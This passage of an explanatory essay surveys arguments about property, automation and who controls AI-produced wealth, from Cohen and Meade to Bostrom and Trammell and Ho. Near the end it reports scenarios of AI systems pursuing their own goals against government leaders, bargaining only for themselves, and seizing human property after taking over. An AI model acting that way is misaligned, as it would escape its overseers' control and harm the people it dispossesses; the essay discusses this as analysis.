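The American philosopher Morris Cohen (1927), in *Property and Sovereignty*, thought that owning things always brings some power of this kind over people. (He is not the G. A. Cohen who criticized Nozick.) Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Morris Cohen argued that the first includes some of the second:

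1. Private property is essentially a right to exclude other people.
2. So anyone who wants to use a thing needs its owner's consent.
3. People can't live without some things, such as food and land.
4. So whoever owns those things can make people who lack them do what the owner wants.

Feudal lords exercised this power openly. A lord held the local court along with the land, and could decide whom his ward married. The power is harder to see in a money economy because a tenant pays rent instead of serving the landlord. But most tenants have to serve somebody else to earn the rent. Cohen also compared owners' income to a tax. When a court rules that a gas company may earn 6 percent on its investment, it gives the company a claim on goods that nobody has produced yet.

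He didn't think this counted against private property as such, because people need government of some kind. He argued that property law should meet the standards we apply to other forms of government. Ada does badly by those standards because nobody elected her, nobody can remove her, and she could leave her position to a child in her will.

The property theorist Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees with Cohen that private property and political sovereignty are alternative ways of governing, but denies that more of one simply means less of the other. For example, owners who want strong rights against strangers also want a lot of help from the government. This usually gives the public some power over owners, because a government that sends police to guard a fence can set conditions for doing so. If Ada's machines can guard the fence themselves, the public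 loses much of that power.

### What the power to refuse is worth

When one group controls resources that everyone needs to survive, people without property have to work for that group. Widerquist thinks this makes them unfree, even if the pay is decent. He defines freedom as the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people. To protect it, he wants an unconditional income at least large enough to cover everyone's basic needs. A cleaner who received it could turn down a bad job without going hungry.

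The power to refuse has protected workers from orders and has also given them bargaining power. Suppose each of Ada's 99 neighbors produces 20 units a year on her land and she pays each of them 12. If they all refuse to work, she loses 8 units per person, or 792 a year. After she replaces them with machines, she loses nothing if they refuse.

Automation therefore takes away workers' bargaining power, but people may still need protection from owners. An owner like Ada, who has no use for anyone's labor, might still want votes, silence, flattery or the last unfenced acre. A neighbor with a secure income can refuse her, but one whose only income is a monthly payment from her can't, however large the payment is. If the government pays instead, the neighbor can defy Ada but may have to be careful about defying the government.

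Widerquist's case for an unconditional income doesn't depend on there being jobs to refuse. But without jobs, recipients have no other way to support themselves if the income stops, so it matters much more who can stop it.

### Meade and Rawls on spreading ownership

The British economist James Meade anticipated this problem in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He observed that an efficient wage depends on labor's marginal product, which is the output an additional worker adds. Automation could lower that marginal product while raising output per person. Efficient wages would then make up a shrinking share of a growing total, and the rest would go to property owners.

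He used a simple formula to work out what this would do to incomes. Let *q* be the labor share, *p* the richest group's share of income from property, and *l* its share of earnings. The group's share of all income is

$$i = p(1-q) + lq$$

Meade estimated that in 1959 the 5 percent of people in the United Kingdom with the highest incomes received 66 percent of income from property but only 17 percent of earnings. If those two figures stay the same, the group's share of all income depends on *q*:

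| Share of income that comes from work | Share of all income going to the richest 5 percent |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 19% |
| 85% | 24% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 0% | 66% |

Meade thought the British figure was about 85 percent at the time. He didn't calculate the last row, but it follows from his formula. He feared a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which a few enormously rich owners employ other people as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids, but even these jobs would exist only if the rich still wanted human servants.

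He considered several remedies. A high minimum wage would help the people who kept their jobs, but employers would hire fewer people. A welfare state that taxed the rich to support the poor would avoid this, because wages could fall as low as efficiency required without leaving anyone destitute. But the taxes would have to be so steep that they discouraged work, saving and risk-taking, and property would remain as unequally distributed as before.

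Meade cared about that inequality for its own sake. Someone with a lot of property can defy an employer or an official because they can live on that property for a while. Someone without property has to keep working for an employer or keep qualifying for public payments. Equal incomes would not remove this difference. He therefore recommended looking more closely at two more radical remedies, a socialist state and a *property-owning democracy*, in which private property remains but every citizen owns a moderate amount.

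Citizens of Meade's property-owning democracy would get much of their income from what they owned, so work would become more a matter of choice. Unpleasant jobs would have to pay very well. People who wanted to act, paint or dance could do so on a lower income without starving, and they would perform for people of the same standing rather than for rich patrons.

An equal distribution would not necessarily last. Meade wrote the yearly growth rate of a person's property as

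$$k = \frac{S(E + VK)}{K} = \frac{SE}{K} + SV$$

where *K* is the property, *E* the person's earnings, *V* the rate of return and *S* the fraction of income saved. Suppose two people each earn 100 units a year, save a fifth of their income and get a 5 percent return. If one owns 1,000 units and the other owns 100,000, the smaller property grows by 3 percent a year and the larger by about 1 percent, so the gap narrows in relative terms.

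Without wages, *E* is zero and both properties grow by 1 percent. In practice the larger one would probably grow faster, since Meade found that large properties earned higher returns in Britain, and he expected people with higher incomes to save a larger share of their income. Wages have been one of the main ways for small owners to catch up. A property-owning democracy without wages would have to rely much more on taxes on wealth, gifts and inheritances to keep ownership spread out.

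Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" and much of the idea from Meade. In *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, O'Neill explains that although what Rawls called welfare-state capitalism may provide a generous minimum income, Rawls rejected it because control of the economy and much of politics "rests in few hands". Rawls wanted to spread capital before people enter the market, instead of correcting their incomes afterward. O'Neill adds that Rawls's system would tax large inheritances and gifts and limit the influence of private money on politics, perhaps through public funding of parties and elections.

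O'Neill supports Rawls with the example of a society where a small elite makes every decision about investment and production. Taxes and payments could give everyone the same income, but the elite would still decide what the economy produced and which roles were open to everyone else. The payments might even make things worse if recipients came to see themselves as passive beneficiaries and lost some self-respect.

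This is a good objection to relying on payments alone, but spreading ownership doesn't necessarily spread control either. Meade expected citizens to pool their property in insurance companies and investment trusts, where specialists would choose the investments. Suppose each of the 100 people in the valley owns nine of the 900 machines. If each person directs their own nine, Ada has lost her power over the others. If they all put their machines into a fund that Ada manages, she makes much the same decisions as before. It is a gain that the others can now replace her as manager, but they have to agree to do so.

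### Whether the public should own AI companies

Furendal's argument about training data, discussed earlier, supports sharing the gains from AI but does not show that the public should run the companies. He gives two further arguments for public ownership, both based on democracy.

One argument is that people should have a say in decisions that apply to them. A few people in technology companies decide what kind of AI to build, and the public never authorized them to. Voters can elect politicians who regulate the companies, but Furendal thinks this indirect influence may not be enough. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1985 that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing economic enterprises.

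Dahl wanted workers to govern the firms that employed them. His comparison between firms and states is strongest for workers, because they take orders from managers much as citizens obey laws. A fully automated firm has no workers, so Furendal has to rely on the claims of everyone the firm affects. That is a weaker basis, because private decisions affect other people all the time. Readers aren't entitled to vote on a novel's plot, for example, even if the novel changes how millions of people think. The argument works better for a company whose products most people can't avoid, but even there it might justify strict regulation or public seats on the board without requiring full public ownership.

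Furendal also argues that rich AI companies could weaken democracy. They can lobby for lenient rules, and firms that can easily move abroad discourage governments from raising taxes. Paying everyone a share of the profits wouldn't solve this, and regulation might not either, because the companies could become powerful enough to undermine the regulators. He therefore sees public ownership as a safeguard, and finds this concern the most compelling reason for it.

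But the same concern applies to state ownership. Furendal acknowledges that if a state isn't democratically controlled, a small political elite could abuse its ownership of the means of production. When private firms own the machines, officials and owners can at least restrain each other. A government that owned all the machines and commanded the police could cut off its critics' incomes. Furendal also notes that nationalization might empower Americans to take over Silicon Valley's largest companies, but most of the world's people would still have no influence over them.

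He mentions several arrangements less drastic than full nationalization, including seats for citizens' organizations on AI companies' boards and public funds that hold shares in those companies. These would give the public some control without putting everything under one authority, so they seem a better answer to the worry about concentrated power.

### From charity to off switches

Most proposals for sharing the wealth from AI are about money. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, instead order the proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the capital that produces the wealth. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to include robots that can do physical work. The last column of the table adds an obvious way each arrangement could fail.

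| Proposal | What citizens control | How their income could stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The donors change their minds |
| Universal basic income | Their votes, which influence taxes and regulation | The government cuts the payment, or firms move beyond its reach |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A government that acts as a shareholder for them | The government spends the fund on something else |
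| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, possibly with votes | They sell the shares, or whoever runs the companies stops paying dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can direct, shut down or destroy | Somebody disables the switches |

Trammell and Ho warn that control has more than one dimension. A democratic government that voted its fund's shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than scattered individual shares would, especially non-voting ones.

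Their main reason for giving people control is historical. Industrialization gave employers a reason to want workers who could read and who lived close together in cities. Literacy and living close together also made it easier for workers to organize and strike for political rights. Once robots do all the work, a strike has no effect. If people could switch off some of the machines, they would regain something like the power to strike.

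The case for cash is that people know what they want. They could use a basic income to buy voting shares or a family farm if they wanted more security, or spend it all and trust that the next payment would come. Trammell and Ho see three possible reasons to hand out capital instead. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. A government might be able to manage investments for everyone more cheaply. And concentrated control could endanger the whole society, for example if the richest owners had armies of drones.

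The danger to society is the best of these reasons, because it explains why people might sell their control even if they understood its value. Suppose the valley is safe from domination as long as most people keep their votes in the company that runs the machines. Selling one vote to Ada makes almost no difference to anyone's safety, so a modest price will tempt each person. But if most people sell, everyone loses that protection. This is also an argument for making such shares inalienable.

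In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels give a different reason to prefer capital to cash. They argue that basic income is a handout that divides people into givers and takers, while shares would give everyone a stake in the economy. They point to Australia, where compulsory contributions from employers and employees have built up nearly $4.2 trillion in retirement savings since 1992. They recognize that a fund for an economy with few jobs would need money from a source other than employment.

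The size of the stake matters too. In 2025, US legislators created investment accounts that start some young children off with $1,000. At a return of 5 percent a year, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18 and then yields about $120 a year. A stake this small is not enough to live on or to give its owner influence over a company.

Kill switches would give people the most direct control, but Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to illustrate how far control could go. They admit that it may sound cartoonish and that installing ways to destroy critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous. If each of the valley's 100 people could shut down nine machines, one angry person could stop 1 percent of them, and 50 people acting together could stop half, roughly as in a strike. But if the nine machines run a hospital, shutting them down would hurt the patients before it hurt Ada. She could also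 have the machines build 900 more without switches, which would halve the share that her neighbors could stop. The switches would protect her neighbors only if someone could make her install them in every new generation of machines.

### Opening AI companies to the world's investors

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a system closer to the present one. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Bostrom argues that existing property law may be more reliable than a new institution designed in a hurry. Powerful people who owned shares would also want that law upheld, and rival countries could invest in the leading project instead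 of racing against it.

He concedes that share ownership is very unequal, estimating its worldwide Gini coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92, but asks what the realistic alternative is. If the United States nationalized AGI and gave every American an equal stake, about 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. By that measure, selling shares to the world is slightly more equal than nationalization.

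The comparison is convincing for profits but much less so for control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares with, as an illustration, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Suppose the public buys a million shares with one vote each, and the founders hold a thousand shares with 1,000 votes each. If every share earns the same profit, the founders get about a thousandth of the profits and half of the votes. Bostrom says that votes, like profits, should ideally be widely distributed. But people with no savings can't buy shares, and a government that has promised not to nationalize the company has given up one way of correcting the result. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor, who would then depend on how those institutions used the votes.

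### Whether the owners would keep paying

People whose income comes from others who don't need them have reason to worry that the payments will stop. Ada could easily afford to restore her neighbors' old incomes. In Bostrom's larger example, someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give each person alive about ten solar systems by donating a thousandth of those resources. But being able to afford a gift doesn't oblige anyone to keep giving. Trammell and Ho imagine rich people who cooperate with one another only as long as each of them donates to everyone else. One falling-out could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

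They also see reason for optimism because nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work employers don't value highly, including disabled, destitute and elderly people. Tax evasion doesn't usually make these payments collapse, because other taxpayers fund a legal system that forces evaders to pay.

This is good evidence that people can receive support without being economically useful, but all of it comes from societies where most adults could work. Retired people also vote, most workers expect to retire one day, and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. Ada doesn't expect to be in her neighbors' position one day. If nearly everyone outside a small group of owners lived on public payments, the payments would lose much of their current political support.

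Democracy might make up for that. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why rich elites have sometimes given poor people the vote. The elite would rather pay taxes than face a revolution, but a promise to pay isn't credible, because the danger of revolution comes and goes.

Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in only one year out of five. The rich promise each poor person 100 units a year, but everyone expects them to pay only in the dangerous years, so the promise is worth about 20 units a year. If a revolution would bring each poor person 50 units a year on average, allowing for damage and the chance of defeat, the poor should revolt while they can. The rich can prevent this by giving them the vote. Because the vote is hard to take away again, a majority can keep setting taxes in safe years as well as dangerous ones, and 100 units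 every year is better for the poor than a revolution.

If the risk of revolution fell to zero, perhaps because AI systems defended the government, the elite would have no special reason to agree to the payments. Goldstein and Salib consider this possibility but doubt that the risk will vanish. New technology might give ordinary citizens access to more powerful weapons, so rulers could have more to fear than they do now. AI systems that defend a government might also have their own goals and come into conflict with its leaders. If those systems were poor, they might want redistribution too.

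Cheap weapons could bring Ada's neighbors a larger share, but they could also get many people killed. AI systems that bargained with Ada for a share might bargain only for themselves.

The theory also depends on the vote being hard to take away. A leader who wants to cancel elections needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and others to keep the country running, and enough of them may refuse. If machines can do all these jobs and follow the leader's orders, refusal no longer stops the coup. A constitution that was secure when government depended on millions of people could become much less secure. It would therefore be safer to arrange for payments and control before people lose their bargaining power. Trammell and Ho similarly warn that the range of politically possible arrangements may begin to shrink.

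### Whether human property would survive

The essay *On Owning Galaxies* goes further and predicts that Ada may lose her property too. It argues that property rights have always depended on somebody's power to enforce them, and that AI systems far more capable than people would have that power instead. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger. Several AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid damaging fights, but people would have no part in the agreement. They would be like Hume's weak creatures, who can own nothing unless we allow it.

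The prediction depends on the AI systems' goals, which may differ from those of the Spanish, who wanted gold. If developers build systems that obey the law and serve their owners, those systems could make existing property much harder to take away, and Ada's fence might stand for as long as her machines kept running. Her neighbors could then have more to fear from secure property rights than from the collapse of those rights.

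Whether owners can keep their property is also a separate question from whether they are entitled to it. The Spanish conquest didn't show that the Aztecs had no right to their gold, and Ada's claim to the valley would be no better if no one could ever take it from her.

*On Owning Galaxies* also argues that even an AI system that aimed to serve humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. Unlike the prediction about who will be strongest, this argument assumes that present owners have no good claim to what they hold, which they would dispute. A well-meaning system would still have to decide whether Ada or her neighbors had the better claim to the 90,000 units, and its power to enforce that decision wouldn't make it right.
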